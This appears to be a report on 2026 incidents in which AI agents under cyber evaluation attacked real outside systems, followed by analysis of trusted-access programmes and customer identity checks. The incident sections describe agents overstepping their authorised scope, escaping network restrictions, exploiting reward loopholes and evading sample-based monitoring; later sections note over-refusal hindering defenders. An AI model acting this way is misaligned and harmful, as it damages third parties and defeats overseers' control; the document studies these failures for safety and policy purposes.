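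OpenAI's staff received plenty of feedback but did not act on what it meant. One reason may be that signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. Irregular gives this explanation for missing the incidents itself. It says ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in such a test, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This is plausible for a reviewer trying to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, but less convincing where the customer wanted no internet access, since any outside traffic would have been a warning. Irregular also says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which leaves little time for such checks. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after the fact, so the January breach went unnoticed until August.

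The on-call staff at OpenAI could have recommended stopping the test on 27 June but did not. OpenAI was also slow to stop everything once it had decided to. It halted the active ExploitGym runs soon after the July alert, but did not report that all work with the research model's family had been shut down until 23 July, and it found one more copy running on 29 July. The company now plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. Carlucci and colleagues had searched developers' public documents for who held this authority and found nobody named.

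Notification was uneven too. OpenAI told the maker of the shared service about a flaw on 6 July, but had not yet linked its agents to any outside victim. Irregular told OpenAI about the contractor case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had raised it with Irregular. The public learned of Google's breaches about four months after they happened. Irregular says the industry needs clearer ways to share such information, which matters most for a contractor whose mistake can affect all its customers at once. A later section covers legal duties to report, along with California's suit against OpenAI.

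### Blaming the model

The companies' accounts blame both the organisation and the model, and Anthropic changed its mind about the balance.

OpenAI's report draws separate lessons for security and alignment. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also calls the agents' behaviour misaligned. It found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards in training by getting around restrictions, and that the model probed its surroundings more as one training run went on.

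In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the task. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what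 they said they believed.

Irregular still puts little weight on how the models behaved. It says the incident with the matching name reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have exploited it. The poor protection explains how the models were able to break in, but not why they tried.

There is a good case for putting the models' conduct first. A model that kept to its authorised task would have done no harm, even in a badly secured environment, and weak security doesn't excuse breaking into another organisation's systems. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

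Another case from July supports this view because the agents' internet access was deliberate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had named the networks they were allowed to attack but had not explained how they could use the internet. Mythos 5 targeted a real software project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI later found the model would continue even when told that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The conditions were similar, so most of that difference must come from the models.

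An experiment at OpenAI suggests instead that a model's surroundings matter. OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and software that it uses in its coding product, and in preliminary tests their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. Together, the two experiments are close to the comparison that the debate about model safety lacked, since one changed the model and the other changed its surroundings. Both changes had a large effect, but the results don't show which matters more, because the experiments used different models, measured different behaviour and were run by companies studying their own products.

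Closing the connection would probably have been enough in the contractor cases, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. Isolation is also easier and more reliable than changing a model's behaviour. The Hugging Face case is harder because OpenAI did restrict the connection, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. As models get better at finding such flaws, containment depends increasingly on whether they try to get out.

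The models' conduct also has organisational causes, because models learn habits from training tasks that people select, often in a hurry. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that flawed tasks, which a model can cheat on or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. When the company froze changes to its training tasks in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for various problems. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left bad tasks in use for longer.

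### What the companies changed

OpenAI has restricted network access from its research systems and put independent barriers around high-risk tests. It is also extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, and aims to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools. The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but no outsider has confirmed this. In a later post, OpenAI says that a significant number of tests and training runs remain paused until it has moved them to more secure systems.

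Anthropic's experience suggests that effort alone is not enough. From April, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and tightened its internal systems. It admits that this campaign overlooked evaluations, especially those in contractors' environments. It had relied mainly on a single layer of defence for those, which was how the environments were configured.

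It has since written practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should:

- verify the isolation before every evaluation;
- confirm that each task has a solution;
- state what is out of bounds as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet";
- monitor runs as they happen and stop any that go outside the agreed scope.

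Each item corresponds to something that went wrong in 2026. Anthropic says partners must meet these requirements before they run such models, so a tester that ignores them could lose access. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents, but another new type, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

Irregular has promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and fresh checks on fictional names before each run. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and stopping conditions. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta told the BBC it was investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts.

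These are mostly promises that the companies make and check themselves. The Decoder reports that METR has argued for independent investigations that also assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes. METR's remit at OpenAI excluded that question. Anthropic has given METR more freedom, with an initial eight-week agreement to investigate the four incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic also offered six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that METR may publish its findings, and that Anthropic can request redactions only in categories defined in advance.

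Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but doubted that the team was large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank examination, and Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

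## Trusted access to models with strong cyber and biology skills

People other than developers also have reasons to run a model without its usual safeguards. A firm that tests banks' defences needs to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and a model that refuses to write attack code is little help. OpenAI and Anthropic now vet such customers and give those who pass a less restricted model. Both companies call this trusted access. Vetting helps establish who is asking and why, which is some of the information that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing inside the model.

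### Using a model without having a copy

Trusted access is a stricter version of structured access, in which users send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer keeps the parameters and training code, which users would need to build an altered version. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, and gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example.

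The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the software, like refusal training, or procedural, like vetting. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away applicants who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing these limits by changing the model or building their own.

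The developer loses most of this control over an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain and pass on. Shevlane discusses ways to protect downloaded copies, such as making a model harder to retrain, but considers it much better to put controls on servers.

Releasing only part of a model doesn't solve the problem either. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could still get the chatbot working with substitute code they found online.

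Both companies use structured access to favour defenders. This approach, called differential access, gives the people who protect systems a capability earlier than others get it, or in a stronger form.

### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which is as ambiguous as Narayanan and Kapoor's marketing email. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had been getting in the way of legitimate work. Under the pilot, users could verify their identity to do riskier work, and research teams that needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only tier.

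In a later example from OpenAI, an unverified user asked the default GPT-5.5 model for a working exploit for a published flaw in a popular web framework. The model either triggered a warning or declined and offered defensive help, such as a scanner that identifies affected versions. That is enough for an administrator deciding what to update, but a tester who has to prove that an attack works needs the exploit.

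OpenAI launched Daybreak, its security product suite, in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Many defenders were still running into frequent refusals in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. That month, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general-purpose model. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and perform better on some specialised attack tasks.

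OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each option completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

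Removing the outside filters made almost no difference to these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused them, so OpenAI had to train another model to serve the Red tier. A model's own refusals can evidently be a strong barrier, at least when nobody is trying hard to bypass them. However, the test measures willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was more willing but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

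Blue has since covered a smaller share of the newest models. By late November, according to OpenAI, it reduced refusals only on GPT-6 Sol and older models. Organisations needed Red for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, required both Red and a further approval.

### Anthropic's route from Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group and a stronger model. In April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important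 software. It offered them up to $100m in usage credits.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. It conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions.

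In August, Anthropic began sharing the capability in another way. Customers on its enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but they could not instruct the model directly and received only a list of findings and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model. The arrangement extends Shevlane's idea, since the user no longer even operates the tool.

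On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification programme into one scheme with three tiers. All three include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised attacks on systems, and writing tools for them | Organisations, up to 75 users |
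| Specialized Access | Also attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations, up to 25 users |

### One firm's application

Suppose a firm with six staff, in its third year, tests the defences of local hospitals and wants Red Team Access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an administrator applies through a web portal and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, along with proof of their own identity. A larger firm might qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without these must have existed for a year, publish information about its services, and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a client reference, a redacted report or a statement of work from the past year.

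The firm must then attest that it has certain protections in place, including background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant logins. For background checks, the evidence may be little more than the firm's word. Other requirements are harder to evade because Anthropic's system enforces them. It won't activate the firm's workspace until the workspace's settings comply, and if the firm exceeds its number of seats, every workspace loses access until the firm is back within the limit.

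Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. The firm can use the lower tier while it waits, if it qualifies. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so it needs a second approval to work for its hospital clients, which takes about another week. Its staff may then run the model for a hospital and hand over a report they have checked, but the hospital may not instruct the model or see its raw output.

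The terms still forbid some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. To watch for misuse, Anthropic keeps records of how customers use the models. For Mythos, it normally keeps them for 30 days. This is awkward for a firm whose prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in a hospital's network. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it, and Anthropic is developing a system that stores the records on the customer's side. The section on usage auditing covers whether reviewing such records catches misuse.

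If Anthropic sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

OpenAI's process for individuals puts more weight on verifying and securing the account. Applicants to Daybreak Blue go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that must be present at login, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Members who stop using a qualifying key can lose their approval and have to verify again. An ID check establishes who is applying but gives little indication of what they will do once approved.

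The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI says it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and told users to reapply. In its notice, OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed. The company could withdraw access from all the affected accounts because the model was on its own servers.

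### Biology

Both companies treat biology separately from cyber work. OpenAI offers qualified customers a life-sciences research model, GPT-Rosalind, through a trusted-access programme, and Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program. A firm with Anthropic's Red Team Access for cyber work still faces all of the ordinary biology safeguards.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives some idea of how much those safeguards hinder researchers. Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different restrictions. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the more restricted version scored 74.6% and the less restricted one 75.3%, so the safeguards rarely interfered. Many scientists may therefore not need vetted access. Researchers who study pathogens probably do, and a general benchmark may contain few tasks like theirs.

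Biology researchers are harder to vet than security testers. A tester can show that a hospital authorised an attack on its own network. A virologist can prove employment at a university, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. The benefit of a head start also differs, because defenders can remove a software flaw once they find it, whereas people remain susceptible to a new pathogen until somebody develops and distributes a vaccine or treatment.

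Biology has a second checkpoint outside the model. Shevlane points out that laboratories that print DNA to order have to screen customers' requests. Someone who got a harmful design from a model would still need to get material past that screening or make it another way. In cyber work, the model's output may be the finished weapon, so there may be no later step at which someone could refuse to help.

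### Testing the three tiers

Before expanding its cyber programme, Anthropic tested whether the tiers really differ. It used CyScenarioBench, a benchmark in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of 10 challenges under each set of safeguards. The results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026):

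| Access | Trials in which safeguards intervened | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model's success rate was 67.6% without any safeguards. Red Team members had a success rate of 68%, so their tier effectively gives them the unrestricted model for operations of this kind.

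The gap between the Defense and Red Team tiers is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are less certain. If the 50 Defense trials were independent, 4 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. The real uncertainty is larger because each challenge appeared five times, so the trials were not fully independent. Someone with Defense Access who can retry many times may also succeed more than 8% of the time.

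The test measures how well the filters separate the tiers, but not whether vetting admits the right people, because the researchers assigned the access level themselves. A criminal who got through the Red Team application would get the same unblocked model as an honest tester. To check the vetting, Anthropic could ask outsiders to submit false applications and count how many it approves. It could also report how many approved customers later lost access for misuse.

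The results also don't show how often the filters stop legitimate defensive work. The benchmark consists of multistage operations, which Defense Access is supposed to restrict, so by that standard the 46 interventions are mostly a success. A hospital analyst would learn more from how often the same filters interrupt a malware investigation. Anthropic warns that approved users may still see some mistaken refusals.

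### What partners found

The best evidence for the programmes is the number of flaws they have found. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, were of high or critical severity.

The partners' figure is limited because it comes from a survey with only 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings differently. ETV Bharat adds that fewer than half disclosed how many flaws they had repaired, often because the work was still under way. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches released so far, about 7% of the flaws found. The true repair rate could be much higher because so many partners did not disclose their repairs.

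CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater than the survey shows. Glasswing had roughly 200 members by the summer, so if each of the 33 reports came from a different member, scaling up to the full membership would multiply the total by about six. That calculation assumes that members who didn't reply found as much, on average, as those who did. But organisations with impressive results may have been more willing to report them, and a few very large companies could account for much of the total.

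The survey also has no comparison group, and partners would have found some of these flaws anyway with older models or human testers. Several told Anthropic that the models had saved them months or years, which suggests that the benefit was large but doesn't measure it. A count of flaws is also only a proxy for safety. Finding one critical flaw in software that millions of people use improves safety more than finding a thousand minor ones in a program that nobody can reach from outside.

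Even so, the programmes were probably useful. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined, both in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Google fixed the more serious one and gave it a public identifier, so the evidence for this result doesn't come only from OpenAI.

### Who gets the better tools

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objects that security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also depend on whether an AI company lets them use its best model.

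The early lists favoured large firms. Of the 17 participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or asset managers. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks were on that list and were also Glasswing launch partners. One reason to start with such companies was that a single repair by a large software supplier protects all its customers. But three of the five sell security products, and their smaller competitors had to wait for access.

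The developers also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells a code-scanning product that runs on Mythos, and OpenAI sells Daybreak. Both limit what other firms may build with the less restricted models. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model, and OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members to use their access in customer-facing products, directing them to a partner programme instead. These limits have a sound safety reason, since a resold service could give access to people nobody has vetted. But they also protect the developers from competition, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which motive led to a particular refusal.

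In reply, Shevlane argues that structured access need not concentrate power in technology companies, because other bodies could make the decisions or governments could regulate the companies. Anthropic said in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. Published criteria also help, because a firm that meets them can point to them, which it couldn't do when membership was by invitation. But the company still interprets the criteria, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

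Involving a government in access decisions shifts control from the developer to that government. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so an electricity company in another country may depend on how the US government views it. Customers have already lost access for political reasons, when US export controls forced Anthropic to make Mythos 5 unavailable. Anthropic later restored it to a set of American organisations after the government approved.

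Independent researchers have a related complaint. They can join the basic tier of either programme but can't currently apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access. A freelancer may be as skilled as the staff of an accredited firm, but has no employer to run background checks or control devices. The rule is easy to defend as a way of reducing risk, but it leaves some people who have always found serious flaws on their own with weaker tools than their salaried colleagues.

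Poorer countries are also at a disadvantage. The June expansion of Glasswing covered organisations in more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that the newcomers included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which are not among the defenders with the fewest resources. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and users need a paid subscription and a suitable security key to join.

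The companies have tried to reduce these gaps with money and indirect access. Anthropic set up a $35m fund of credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits and infrastructure operators to request subsidised use. Repairs to widely used browsers and operating systems also reach people whose governments never joined a programme, but they do much less for software written for one place. If nobody with access examines a small country's tax portal, its flaws remain until somebody else finds them.

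### Stolen accounts and unruly agents

Every approved user is another route to the model. Roughly 200 Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access, where each may have up to 25 users, for a maximum of about 5,000 people. Suppose the chance that an attacker takes over any one account in a year is *q*, and that the accounts are independent. The chance of at least one takeover among *n* accounts is

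1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is one in 1,000 and there are 5,000 accounts, the chance of at least one takeover is more than 99%, and the expected number is five. The rate is invented, but the calculation shows why good security at each partner doesn't guarantee that the whole group stays secure. Reports of unauthorised access to Mythos make the worry more than hypothetical, although such access doesn't by itself mean that anyone did harm.

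Physical keys, limits on seats and company-controlled devices all reduce *q* or *n*. Giving users only results, as Anthropic's scanner does, limits what an intruder can do after getting in. A stolen account is a much smaller loss than a stolen model, because the developer can close the account once it notices the theft and may have a record of what the intruder asked. If thieves copied the model's parameters, the developer could not cut off their access or see what they asked.

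Vetting also does nothing to stop agents from attacking outside organisations without being asked, as they did in the test breaches. An honest employee of our six-person firm could authorise a test of one hospital and find that the agent has moved on to another. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to isolate the work, state which systems are in scope, and use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. In August it was "strongly encouraging" that mode but did not require it. A developer that already requires a physical key to protect the account could reasonably require this review too.

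### How much time restriction buys

Withholding a model protects people only while attackers have nothing as good. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. An attacker can run an open-weight model without applying for access.

If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement on 7 April, comparable open-weight models would appear between early August and early November. How much of a head start each group of defenders got depends on when it was let in:

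| Defenders | Start of access to Mythos models | Head start with a 4-month lag | Head start with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so partners | 7 April | 4 months | 7 months |
| About 150 more | 2 June | 2 months | 5 months |
| Enterprise customers, scan results only | 21 August | None | 2½ months |
| Members of the three-tier programme | 6 October | None | 1 month |

These figures are rough because some partners had the model several weeks before the announcement, and a lag estimated from earlier models may not fit this one. Anthropic expected a longer lag. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it thought similar systems could be widely available in six to 12 months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. That would be December 2026 at the earliest. On either estimate, the first partners got several months of early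 access and later applicants got much less.

Defenders also need time to fix the flaws they find. If our firm waits two weeks for approval and its hospital client takes three months to test and install repairs, a four-month lag leaves two weeks to find the flaws. A seven-month lag leaves a comfortable three and a half months. Faster repairs could therefore help as much as tighter restrictions. Patching is the part of the work that matters most here, and Glasswing's figures on it are incomplete.

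Each new restricted model gives defenders with access a new head start, though critics can fairly say that restriction only postpones the problem. Defenders can stay several months ahead of attackers, who have to work with weaker tools, as long as the lag lasts and defenders keep fixing the flaws they find. A four-month lead is worth having when one model can find thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks.

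The case for a particular restriction weakens over time. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, refusing an independent researcher on a hosted model does little to stop attackers, who can download the open-weight one. OpenAI's tiers partly allow for this, because Blue members get fewer refusals on older models while the newest models require Red membership. But neither company's published rules commit it to loosening a restriction when open-weight models catch up. AISI's cyber tests would be a practical trigger. When an open-weight model matched a restricted one on those tests, the developer would have to justify keeping the restriction.

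## Identity checks on AI customers and what banking shows

The vetting behind trusted access starts with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a company verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they want, before serving them. Some researchers want AI developers to check more of their customers this way, and governments could require it by law. The US has required such checks of banks for decades, and critics of AI checks cite the results as a warning.

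### Four things a check can establish

A developer may want to know that a real person is applying, that the same person uses the account later, that they belong to the organisation they name, and that their purpose is legitimate, but no single document establishes all four.

| What the developer wants to know | Government ID with a selfie | Hardware passkey | Institutional credential |
|---|---|---|---|
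| A real person is applying | Yes, unless the ID is forged or borrowed | No | Only if the institution checked |
| The account is still theirs | Only at the moment of the check | Largely, since each login needs the key | No |
| They belong to the organisation | No | No | Yes, if the institution removes leavers |
| Their purpose is legitimate | No | No | It makes a legitimate purpose more likely |

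Suppose a tester at a small security firm applies for access. Her passport and a live selfie show that she matches a real document, but she could later sell her login or lose it to phishing. A hardware passkey, like the one Daybreak Blue requires, protects the login but gives no information about her, because a criminal can buy the same device. A credential from her employer shows where she works.

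None of these shows what she will do with the model. A hospital's signed request for a security test comes closest, since the developer can ask the hospital to confirm it. Even if the hospital confirms it, she could run the test and also use the model to attack somebody else.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API to verify their identity before using some advanced models. Verification required a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, was that a small minority of developers intentionally broke its usage policies. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the company had recently said it would remove some accounts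 of users from China and North Korea.

Despite its name, this check established little about the organisation. It linked a named person to an account, but a passport doesn't show where its holder works. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called it a "baby step" and told IT Brew that criminals could hijack the credentials of a verified user.

OpenAI's 2026 rules deal with some of these gaps. *API Organization Verification* separates business verification from identity verification, and some products require both. A business gives its legal name, address and registration or tax number, and may have to show that the applicant is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may check these details against official records. An individual presents an original ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, so a fraudster needs a new identity for each new account.

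According to Biometric Update, OpenAI has required individual members of the cyber programme to use a passkey since 1 September 2026. The passkey addresses Litan's point about hijacking but doesn't show what the user intends to do. OpenAI may ask a business about its intended use, though the answer is self-reported.

Anthropic has similar rules. It introduced identity checks in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Individuals need a physical ID and may have to take a selfie, and organisations also give the same company details as applicants to its cyber programme. Users who run out of attempts can ask Anthropic's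 staff to review their case, whereas OpenAI does not allow manual overrides.

### Matching the check to the question

Both companies mostly attach their checks to products and features. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes attaching them to subject matter. The system would work in four steps:

1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into content categories and rate the risk of each.
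2. For each category, the developer chooses a check that users must pass.
3. As the model writes an answer, a classifier determines which category it belongs to.
4. If the user hasn't passed the check, the system refuses and explains which one would unlock the answer. In borderline cases it might answer and keep a fuller log.

In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. These restrictions are meant to stop people from splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of those proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone trying to help a virus evade the immune system.

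How verification affects honest users depends on whether the model already answers their questions. If it refuses a question, verification gives them a way to get an answer. Attackers could get answers the same way, so the check has to stop nearly all of them. If the model already answers the question, verification makes it less convenient to use. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect 0.85% of queries, based on a keyword search of topics in a million Claude conversations. The search probably counts many harmless questions, because its keywords include "neuro" and "protei", but it leaves out business customers. Biologists would bear most of the inconvenience.

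Wybitul puts the one-time price of an ID check at under $2 per user, although the Stripe service the paper cites starts at $2. At $2 each, checking a million users would cost about $2m in fees, and the developer would also have to pay staff to handle failures and appeals. An ID check doesn't show whether someone has a good reason to want a CRISPR protocol. Wybitul expects it mainly to leave a trail for investigators and to deter people who fear being traced, but nobody has tested the complete system.

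Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on banks' customer checks. Banks must form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, and they examine higher-risk customers more closely. The paper suggests that before granting access to dual-use capabilities, developers could ask for government ID, search news reports and lists of known terrorists, and review an applicant's past queries.

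The paper also suggests asking users to state their intended use, much as some universities require researchers to submit dual-use experiments for approval. A developer can't confirm this statement at first, but can later compare it with what the user does. If a customer who applied to test one hospital suddenly multiplies its usage, or the account changes hands, the developer has reason to review the account. This monitoring can also produce false alarms.

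### Eight premises and a defender's answers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a critique of KYC mandates for AI in November 2026. It accepts such checks when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, but argues that the case for a broad mandate depends on eight premises.

| Premise | Cato's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. People are generally free to do business, and companies choose what records to keep | None |
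| 2. Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime | No clear line separates risky cyber work from routine work, and firms may avoid the field |
| 3. Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate | Nobody has properly tested tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practice |
| 4. Reducing the risk requires knowing more about the customer | Banks collect a great deal and have little to show for it |
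| 5. Companies can detect the risky transactions precisely | Honest testers and criminals type the same prompts, and criminals lie |
| 6. Companies won't collect needless data or misuse it | Records would expose business plans and unpatched flaws |
| 7. Detection leads to enforcement | Many culprits are abroad, and agencies lack money and staff |
| 8. Enforcement serves the common interest | The burden falls hardest on start-ups, which protects the largest AI companies |

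A defender of KYC can accept the first premise too, as long as the exceptions are narrow. To separate risky work from routine work, the defender can point to the cyber programmes' tiers, which already distinguish analysing malware from attacking a live system. A law could require identity checks only for particular capabilities and exempt routine patching. However, a statute with a fixed list of capabilities could be out of date within months, while a company can revise its tiers quickly.

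Cato's alternatives are good ideas, and better security practice has the advantage of not requiring anyone to prove their identity. But tougher penalties deter only people who expect to be identified, so they work better alongside identity checks. Cato wants rigorous trials of the alternatives first, but KYC for AI hasn't had one either. A developer could run one by requiring identity checks for a random half of the new customers who want to use a sensitive feature, then comparing the misuse it finds in each half.

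The objection about identical prompts partly supports identity checks. Cato imagines a tester for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware gang both asking a model to map a network's exposed services. Only information about the users can distinguish the two, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor looked outside the model. Cato replies that criminals will lie, so the check will "filter for candor, more so than criminality". This is a strong objection to a questionnaire, but a weaker one to a check of records that the applicant doesn't control, such as a business register or a client's confirmation.

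Criminals can still borrow an identity, register a genuine company or spread their work across several providers. Spreading work this way resembles structuring, the offence of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid cash reports. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person doesn't affect accounts at other companies, or open-weight models that require no account.

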